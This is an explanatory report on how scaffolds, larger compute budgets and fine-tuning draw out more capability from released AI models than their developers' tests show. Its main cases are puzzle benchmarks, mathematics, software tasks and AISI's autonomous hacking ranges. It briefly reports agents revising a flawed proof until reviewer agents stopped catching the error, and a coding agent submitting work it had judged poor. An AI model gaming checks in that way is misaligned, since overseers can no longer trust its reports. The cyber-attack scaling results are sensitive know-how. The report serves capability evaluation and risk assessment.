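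Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's extended reasoning system, held the previous record of 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq, an outside company, therefore scored higher with Google's technology than Google's own product did, for less than half the price. Poetiq announced its first results on 20 November 2025, the same month that Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the gain came only shortly after release.

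*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes an independent researcher's system that scored even higher, 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. The system generates up to 29 candidate answers. The model produces some by reading the grids as text, some by looking at images of them, and the rest by writing a program that transforms one grid into another. If the early candidates agree, the system stops there. Otherwise, three judges, all copies of GPT-5.2, read every candidate's full reasoning and nominate two answers each. The two answers with the most points become the system's guesses.

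The strongest setting of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, so Land gained 20 points for about 20 times the cost. Higher spending alone doesn't explain the gain, since GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, cost eight times as much as that setting and scored only 1.3 points higher. Some of the gain came from combining GPT-5.2 with models that had different strengths. Eight of the 29 candidates came from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Land found that Opus was the only model to solve several puzzles from text.

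In Land's results on the public puzzles, the system answered 128 of 167 test grids correctly. At least one candidate was right on 144 of them. Taking the most common answers would have got 120. The judges got seven more right by picking an answer that most candidates had missed, and one more by assembling a correct answer from several flawed ones. In one case, twelve candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges identified that the candidates differed only on what happens at the edge of the grid, and used their two guesses to cover both possibilities.

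Detailed prompting had almost the opposite effect from prompting in the arithmetic experiments of 2022. Land told the models to identify the objects, describe the transformation and then apply it step by step. The more detailed the instructions were, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. Land suggests that the template took up the models' effort and made their candidate solutions too similar. Land observed this during development, without controlled comparisons, but it is consistent with the smaller gains that Davidson and colleagues found from chain-of-thought prompting in more recent models.

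Land developed the design on earlier models in the autumn of 2025, then assembled the final version with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in December and submitted it on December 15. Because the design predated the models it worked on, the result is better evidence of an elicitation gap that existed at release than of a discovery made long afterward. It also shows how quickly people can use an existing scaffold to get more out of a new model. A developer that tests a model only with its own software may miss what the model can do with someone else's software that same month.

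How far these gains extend beyond puzzles is uncertain. Land tuned the system for ARC-AGI-2, ran the official test once and offers no evidence from other fields. Poetiq later claimed 75% with GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports an observer's objection that the approach was specific to the benchmark and might not transfer to real problems. ARC Prize also describes the refinement systems it has seen as specific to one domain, but says general ones are possible wherever something can check the output.

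### A scaffold for research mathematics

Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) applies a similar approach to problems that can take a mathematician weeks. A coordinating agent splits a problem into separate lines of work. Agents on each line search the literature, write code or attempt proofs, and the line is complete only when a group of reviewer agents approves its report. An agent that writes code cannot mark the code finished until it passes its tests.

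Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the system on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark without letting Google see the problems. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Google built it on, scored 19%. The system solved three problems that no system Epoch had previously tested could solve, but failed on two that others had solved.

This looks like a gain after release, because Google published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, three months before it described the system. But the comparison is uneven, because Epoch's usual scaffold caps the number of tokens, while Google's system had no cap, its own tools and up to 48 hours per problem. Its proof-writing agent could also call Gemini Deep Think. Deep Think cannot explain the whole gain, because the full system clearly beat a single call to Deep Think on a separate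 set of 100 research problems. Google does not say how much of the rest came from extra computation and how much from better organisation.

Some cases show how the organisation helped. On a problem about geometric tilings, the system turned the core of the question into a logic puzzle that a standard program could solve, while the models on their own attempted a much harder theoretical proof. On a second problem, the system looked up the exact wording of published theorems, while the models on their own relied on more general results whose conditions they couldn't match to the problem. On a third, reviewer agents caught logical errors.

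However, a language model reviewer is a weaker check than an automated pass-or-fail test. Google found that in rare cases an agent kept revising a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer detect the flaw. People also found these errors hard to detect.

The benchmark run also excluded any help from a mathematician. In ordinary use, the mathematician M. Lackenby asked the system about an open problem in group theory, and it produced a proof that the system's own reviewer marked as wrong. Lackenby saw how to fill the gap, and the problem is now solved. "The system works best when the user is familiar with the area", he says. The same may well be true of harmful uses. If so, an expert could get more from the model than an unaided benchmark score indicates, and a record of use by novices will contain little evidence of this.

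### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzle benchmark, consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Completing levels in fewer actions earns a higher score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results under two harnesses. The standard harness, used for every company's models, carries forward notes that the model selects. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and compacts long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

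| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
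| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

These comparisons were made at a single date, so they show an elicitation gap. The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 points at low effort. With the adapter, the model didn't need to reconstruct its understanding of the game before every move, and its runs cost less at every setting, whereas the gains on ARC-AGI-2 didn't save money.

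Comparing scores across the two harnesses can make progress between models look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

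OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model dwelt on each action and struggled to make progress. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI measured this score itself and had an interest in a higher one, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra on non-public games point in the same direction.

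OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so users of those products saw no improvement when the researchers published their result in July 2026. People who relied on the official score had been underestimating Sol. This reverses the usual worry about a clean record, because ordinary use had a stronger set-up than the test. A record of use in Codex would have been more informative than the leaderboard about what Sol could do over a long task.

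### When a better scaffold adds nothing

In February 2026, METR tested whether using general-purpose scaffolds had made its time horizon estimates too low. Claude Code and Codex seemed likely to do better, since Anthropic and OpenAI had each optimised their product for their own models. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5.

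Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than METR's own scaffold. METR compared them using bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the results that show how much a comparison depends on the particular tasks in the set. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. Codex had a longer one in only 14.5%, which leaned towards METR's scaffold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

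Giving Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed its result. METR had also tried these products with several earlier models, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, and had seen no major improvements. Its transcripts suggest this is partly because companies design these products for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks ran without anyone present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed its own four-step plan, found that the result was poor and submitted it anyway.

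ReAct is itself a scaffold, with tools and feedback, so METR was comparing one competent scaffold with another. This null result is therefore not evidence that a model would do as well without a scaffold. The comparison was also uncertain enough that it could have missed a moderate difference. METR acknowledges that its versions of the products were rough and that it didn't test the GPT-5 variant trained for Codex, although it doubts that the variant would have more than doubled the time horizon.

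*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex mainly made models faster on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Under the standard time limits, the results seem to contradict METR's: GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a general-purpose scaffold, and the smaller GPT 5.4 mini scored 30 points higher. With time limits 32 times as long, the first gap closed and the second shrank to 5 points.

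That may explain why METR saw no advantage for Codex. METR gave each agent millions of tokens, so a slower scaffold could catch up, although the two studies also used different models and tasks. A faster scaffold would still help a company paying for an agent's time, or an intruder who expects to be noticed within the hour. It would be much less useful to someone who can leave a computer running for a week.

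Time limits also affect how much a failure proves. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench ran out of time, with the share ranging from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. Other failures came from defects in the benchmark, which Buchanan and colleagues found in 28 of its 89 tasks. Agents had passed five of these tasks at most 15% of the time, but passed them more than half the time after repairs to the grading. In many of those cases, the agents had already been producing valid solutions.

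### What training models as agents has changed

Developers now train many models to use tools and work through long tasks, which may have left less for scaffolds to add. A trained model can also come to depend on the scaffold it practised with. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested for this dependence in *DCAS*, using SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix 500 real problems reported on GitHub. They ran open-weight models in four scaffolds and compared the original models with versions that other groups had fine-tuned as programming agents. Two of the four fine-tuned models had learned from examples recorded in OpenHands, the most common scaffold for this kind of training, and the other two from other material. Mini-swe-agent, a much simpler scaffold, is about a hundred lines of code and gives the model only a command line.

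| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before agent training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, based on it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA, based on it | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1, based on it | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, before agent training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, based on it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

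Every fine-tuned model did much worse in at least one unfamiliar scaffold. The lowest score, 8.4% for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, was mostly due to a formatting problem rather than weak programming ability. The model wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most attempts contained no usable action. Someone who had tested SWE-Lego only in OpenCode would have concluded that fine-tuning had made it worse.

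Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the divergence to fine-tuning, because the original models' scores varied less across scaffolds. That is true in percentage points but less clear as a ratio, since the original Qwen3-32B scored 3.6 times as high in its best scaffold as in its worst, a wider spread than SERA's or Nex-N1's. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the fine-tuned model beat the original in the same scaffold. In an unfamiliar scaffold, models usually lost part of their gain from fine-tuning, but seldom all of it.

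Buchanan and colleagues trace the evidence for differences between scaffolds in programming back to work such as SWE-agent, a 2024 paper on the interface between a model and a computer. In 2023, a programmer had to supply the tools, the plan and the instructions for recovering from errors, but models now seem able to do some of this design themselves. ARC Prize's scaffold for GPT-6 Astra only had to provide a place and permission to run code. The model wrote its own maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and built a program to check its predictions against what happened.

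In programming and similar computer work, training now probably provides much of what a clever scaffold used to add. METR's 2024 and 2026 results both support this, and ARC Prize expects general refinement techniques to be built into commercial models in the same way. The evidence is indirect because METR's two studies used different tasks and measures. A direct test would run the same scaffolds on several generations of models, with the same tasks and budgets.

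How much a model gains from a more elaborate scaffold also depends on where it starts. It may gain little if it already runs in the scaffold its developer trained it for, but a great deal if it starts in a generic harness, as Sol and Astra did. Training a model as an agent can therefore reduce how much outsiders improve on the developer's own set-up, while increasing how much capability a tester misses by using a different one.

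Large gains over the developer's standard set-up still appear on hard problems where answers can be checked and someone will pay for many attempts, as with the puzzle and mathematics systems. Even these gains may be short-lived. Land says models released after the December 2025 deadline had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and expects it to keep narrowing as base models improve.

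Less is known about work that is hard to score automatically, such as planning a laboratory procedure or running an operation that involves other people, and none of the comparisons above measures it. Developers have less feedback for training models on such work, so more ability may remain untapped. METR raised this possibility in 2024, warning that dangerous capabilities might be further from the tasks OpenAI had optimised for and leave more room for easy improvements. The lack of feedback also makes refinement loops harder to build.

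A clean record should therefore count for more in some areas than others. Programmers used models in competent scaffolds every day, and for the models METR tested, switching to another one would probably have revealed little additional capability. A record of programming use is fairly good evidence about what those models could do at ordinary budgets. It is much weaker evidence about an open-weight model that people ran in a scaffold it had never been trained to use, or about dangerous work that few of its users attempted with suitable tools.

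## Larger compute budgets at the time of use

Testers limit the tokens, turns, hours or dollars that an AI agent may spend on each task, to keep costs down and make results comparable. An agent that reaches the limit before it finishes fails the task, even if it could have solved it with a few more dollars.

### Why long tasks fail first

A fixed token limit lowers scores most on long tasks, because they take more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 software and hacking tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that would take a person a minute, millions on tasks that would take an hour, and billions on tasks that would take a week. These figures are rough, and they rise faster than the curve AISI fitted,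 under which a task forty times as long needs at most about forty times as many tokens.

A limit of a few million tokens gives an agent plenty of room for a ten-minute task but may be far too small for a day-long one. If so, the agent will succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, and evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether the limit caused the failures or the model can't sustain long work at all.

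Extra tokens don't always help, however. AISI says that until recently many models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly raised costs and did little to improve results.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Someone with tokens to spare can let the agent continue a single attempt, so that it can follow up clues, test its work and fix what is broken. Or they can start the task afresh several times and hope that one attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

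1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

The formula is misleading if *p* is an average over different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it solved the mixed tasks half the time. Its average success rate would be 50%, and the formula would predict that ten attempts at each task would solve 99.9% of them. Ten attempts would actually solve about two thirds, because more attempts don't help with tasks the model always fails.

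METR runs a model six times on each task, and a model with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs about half the time. With a few dozen more attempts, a model might therefore solve some of the tasks it failed every time.

The formula also counts a success even if no one can recognise it. Suppose 1% of an agent's answers are right, and a checker accepts all of those along with 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will be wrong. Given a hundred wrong answers, the checker has a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

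### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

Capture-the-flag hacking exercises have a reliable check for success. The agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that it got in.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests in which AISI raised its usual limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular, a security company, raised its own to 1,000 turns. Each tested frontier models released up to November 2025 on part of its own private set of hacking tasks. Both used compaction or something similar to keep long runs going.

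Success rates kept rising with larger budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but newer ones improved more. AISI concluded that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about five points per doubling. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five after that another 100 million.

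The individual runs were inexpensive. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Testing is expensive mainly because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high under a tight token limit because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong failing runs. The limit with the lowest cost per success matters to someone with many possible targets and little money, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to set a higher one.

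AISI acknowledges that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. It also couldn't separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's, although it compared old and new models in the same type of scaffold.

AISI calls its longer exercises cyber ranges. Folkerts and colleagues describe one, The Last Ones, in a 2026 paper from AISI and Irregular on multi-step cyber attacks. The agent starts with a foothold in a simulated corporate network and has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens.

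AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected larger budgets to help. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these results are weak evidence about attacks on organisations that monitor their systems.

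Researchers outside AISI have found similar gains at much smaller budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, on capture-the-flag tasks. It scored 76.1% when they counted only successes that cost up to $0.80, and 86.4% when they allowed up to $2.10. It gained almost nothing on defensive work, in which it had to search security logs to reconstruct an attack. Doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made about 11% more tool calls.

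Kassianik and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work, because an investigator has to choose the right search, and searching more doesn't make up for choosing badly. They tested only one model in this way on the defensive tasks, so it is too early to conclude that cheap computation favours attackers in general.

### Beyond hacking

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended AISI's work to other fields. They tested three generations of two model families: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six ran in the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks:

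- Terminal-Bench, with 86 tasks at a command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 software engineering problems.
- FrontierMath, with 12 hard mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert questions from many subjects.
- HealthBench, with 100 hard medical conversations, each scored against a list of criteria written by doctors.

Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, it could keep submitting until it ran out of tokens, reached 999 submissions or repeated essentially the same answer three times.

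McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources to find the usual limits, but 42 of them gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they converted time or turn limits into estimated tokens. The table shows how many points the models gained when the limit rose from the top of the usual range.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Times larger | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
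|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the limits rose by such different factors. Software shows little gain partly because the comparison starts from a generous limit. Many published tests allow much less, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. (It doesn't specify whether that is a relative increase or percentage points.)

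The mathematics result is less certain than it looks because the test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11 or 12 points means solving one or two more. The margins of error for the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are also almost as large as the gains.

A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model couldn't tell which one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept to a correct answer once they found it. The gains without feedback therefore somewhat overstate what someone who can't check answers would get. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

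Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Between the first submission and the end of the run, scores rose by 25.2 points when the models were told whether their answers were right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Such feedback is usually unavailable for a question nobody has answered before, so McFadyen and colleagues consider the feedback condition most realistic where a checker already exists, as it does for computer code or formal proofs.

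### The plateau on HealthBench

HealthBench is the clearest case in which a larger token limit achieved almost nothing. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, then kept giving the same answer, so a higher limit could not help. This repetition ended every run without feedback and 99.5% of runs with feedback, before they had used millions of tokens.

The models improved when they revised their early answers, and 90% of that improvement came within three submissions. Fresh starts appeared to help even more. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting a HealthBench score above 0.38 as a pass. The pass rate was 50.1% with the long run and 78.4% with the ten shorter ones.

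Some of that rise may be due to grading errors. A small language model scored the answers, and it overrated 17% of the submissions used to check it by more than 0.20, compared with the score two stronger models agreed on. Taking the best of ten scores favours answers that the grader overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because the grader was too harsh about as often as it was too generous, but that would be true of an average. If the errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance of at least one overestimate that large in ten submissions. The errors actually clustered on particular questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

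Humanity's Last Exam gives firmer evidence that dividing the budget among several fresh runs raises scores. Ten shorter runs scored 60.6%, compared with 41.7% for one long run, and the benchmark's grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers. The software and mathematics benchmarks gained only 3 to 6 points from the same change, because their tasks need longer runs before an attempt makes progress. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse when McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget.

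Newer models generally gained less from starting over and got further in a single long run. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving at larger budgets. A compute limit that barely affected last year's models may therefore lead a test to underestimate this year's models by much more.

### The effect on time horizons

On its hacking benchmark, AISI usually allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do. In its July summary, AISI recalculated the 80% time horizon with a limit of 50 million tokens, and the figure for the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

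A budget 20 times larger gave a horizon about 7 times longer. If tokens had been the only obstacle, and the tokens needed had grown in proportion to task length, the horizon would have been 20 times longer too. The models evidently failed some long tasks for other reasons.

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since May, when the longest task in the set took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI said then that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though one recent model's horizon also grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks.

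The token limit also affects how fast capabilities seem to improve. For models released over the preceding year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that means a growth rate 1.6 times as high, a horizon that appeared to double every four months at the lower limit would double every two and a half months at the higher one. A forecast of dangerous capabilities based on tests with a low limit could therefore start too low and rise too slowly.

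### Why METR found so little

METR's results on software, by contrast, seem to show little gain from larger budgets. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scaffold comparison described earlier, found that quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its time horizon. In a late 2025 evaluation, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt. The gains beyond 5 million were modest, and METR concluded that the model was unlikely to benefit from a larger budget.

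Different starting points explain much of the disagreement. METR's comparison began at 8 million tokens, and AISI's horizon comparison began at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at AISI, also found almost no further gain on software when the limit was already around 7 million or 16 million. Both groups' results are consistent with large gains on software up to several million tokens and small ones after that.

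The length of the tasks fits this explanation. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes. AISI roughly estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on work of that length, so a budget of 8 million tokens would be enough for many of the tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

It doesn't explain why agents kept making progress on AISI's hacking tasks beyond 10 million tokens. A likely reason is that an agent that hasn't found the flag has clear evidence that it isn't finished, so it has reason to continue, while a programming agent can submit a poor solution and stop. The age of the models isn't the reason, since AISI's March study also included models released in November 2025, the same month as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

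METR staff have seen results on software-related work keep improving when the agent could see its score. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR researcher who blogs as joelbkr recalls expecting models to level off quickly on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. Single attempts did level off, but the best score kept rising as the researchers ran more attempts, because most of the tasks report a score as the agent works. The researcher writes that METR doesn't yet know how far such scaling can go.

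A very large project can also use far more tokens than METR's tasks allowed. In MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI, models rebuild existing software from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on the test and made progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. METR's null result therefore applies to tasks of a few hours or so, and is weak evidence about projects that large.

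### What people could afford, and when

Almost anyone with access to a frontier model could have paid $10 for a long hacking run when the model came out, unless prices fell very steeply over the next few months. AISI's March 2026 finding therefore mostly reflects an elicitation gap that had existed since release. The models didn't improve between November and March, but testers gave them larger compute budgets.

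A larger compute budget helps only if the software running the model can use it. A run of 50 million tokens depends on compaction or some other way of keeping track of the work. Any improvement that relied on a method built after the model's release would be a post-release gain, but AISI's results don't show how much of the improvement relied on such methods.

Falling token prices can produce a post-release gain even if nobody invents anything. AISI's March runs averaged $10 and used at most 50 million tokens each, which implies a price of at least 20 cents per million. A project that takes a billion tokens would then cost at least $200 per attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the fifty attempts needed for a 92% chance would cost at least $10,000. A tenfold drop in price would lower that minimum to $1,000, and many more people could afford to get the same result from the same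 weights.

Whether cheaper computation counts as a gain depends on the user's budget. A government that could spend $10,000 on the day of release only saves money, while someone with $1,000 gains an ability they didn't have before. McFadyen and colleagues make a related distinction when they recommend testing across a wide range of budgets. Results at large budgets help assess well-funded actors, and results at small budgets help assess misuse by people with few resources. A claim about gains from cheaper computation should therefore state the budget it assumes.

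The relevant price is that of running the same weights, not that of a newer model that performs as well. A company that hosts a model sets its price and may withdraw the model before it becomes cheap. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can move it to cheaper hardware.

AISI expects falling token prices to make larger budgets affordable, but it doesn't estimate how quickly. For the tasks METR uses, cost may not have been much of a barrier. An analysis on Redwood Research's blog combined METR's data with token prices and found that newer models were not becoming more expensive relative to human workers on tasks at their 50% time horizon. This is some evidence that longer horizons do not increasingly depend on budgets only rich organisations can afford.

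At the budgets studied so far, most of the hidden capability was available to paying users from the start, but they may not have used it. If most people spent a few cents on each task, a clean record from their use is weak evidence of what the same model would do in a $10 run, and weaker evidence of what it would do in fifty such runs.

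## Fine-tuning released models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike prompts, scaffolds and larger compute budgets. In one well-documented case, fine-tuning with examples written by a stronger model nearly doubled a released model's score on competition mathematics, using about $14 of computing.

### What the training does

In supervised fine-tuning, people collect examples of the output they want, such as questions with worked answers. A training program goes through each answer token by token and checks the probability the model assigned to the next token. It then calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase or decrease would have made that token more probable, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. After enough of these adjustments, the model tends to produce text like the examples.

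Reinforcement learning does without worked answers and needs only a way to score what the model writes. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the program makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), calculates the push that answer *i* receives from its reward *r*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

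Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would get at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. Reinforcement learning is therefore much better at making occasional successes reliable than at producing successes that almost never happen.

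Fine-tuning takes much less compute than the original training because it starts from weights that already encode language, facts and the basics of many skills, learned from trillions of tokens. When DeepSeek fine-tuned other companies' models, it used about 800,000 examples averaging 5,400 tokens. Two or three passes through those examples total 9 to 13 billion tokens, less than 1% of two trillion, which is consistent with the survey by Davidson and colleagues.

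A company that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service can inspect the training data or close the service. With an open-weight model, the copies people downloaded on the first day still work, and their owners can train them with any method, data or stronger model that appears later.

### Two cases from January 2025

In September 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Four months later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 hard questions, each paired with a long line of reasoning and an answer written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (*s1*, 2025). The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. It would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for a similar chip.

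The training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high school students, from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). Muennighoff and colleagues then made the model reason for longer. When it was about to stop and answer, their software suppressed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work and correct a mistake. This raised the score to 17 problems (56.7%), but the two extra problems came from more test-time compute rather than from fine-tuning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, fine-tuning alone raised the score from 49.0% to 56.6%.

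The $14 does not cover preparing the data, which was most of the effort. Muennighoff and colleagues gathered 59,029 questions, collected Gemini's reasoning on all of them, removed those that Qwen models could already solve, and then chose a varied set that favoured long reasoning. The selection made a large difference. The model trained on the selected questions solved 15 AIME problems, while one trained on 1,000 questions picked at random solved only 11. Training on the whole collection took 394 GPU-hours and brought the score to 16, which is no real improvement on a test this small.

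In the same month, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length, and six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. An intermediate version of R1 had written most of the reasoning in those examples. Training a model on examples written by another model, the teacher, is called distillation. Four of the six smaller models started as Qwen2.5 models. The other two started as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, and Llama 3.3 70B, released that December.

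The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME. DeepSeek started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, without Alibaba's instruction training, so the Instruct version's 26.7% is only an approximate baseline. DeepSeek's table of training costs doesn't include the distillations, but at the rate of Muennighoff and colleagues' larger run, training on 800,000 examples would take roughly 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000. Most of the expense was in developing the teacher model, R1. DeepSeek says turning its existing V3 base model into R1 cost $294,000, including experiments that fed into it.

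Both cases are clear post-release gains, because neither teacher was available when Alibaba published the Qwen weights.

### Latent or borrowed?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their base model was originally trained on a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability it already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1 as its own work, states more firmly that the result reveals this. The small number of examples supports this explanation. The grader also judged only 53.6% of the example answers to be correct, so a model could hardly learn much reliable mathematics from them. It could still learn from them to work at length, test its intermediate results and go back when they fail.

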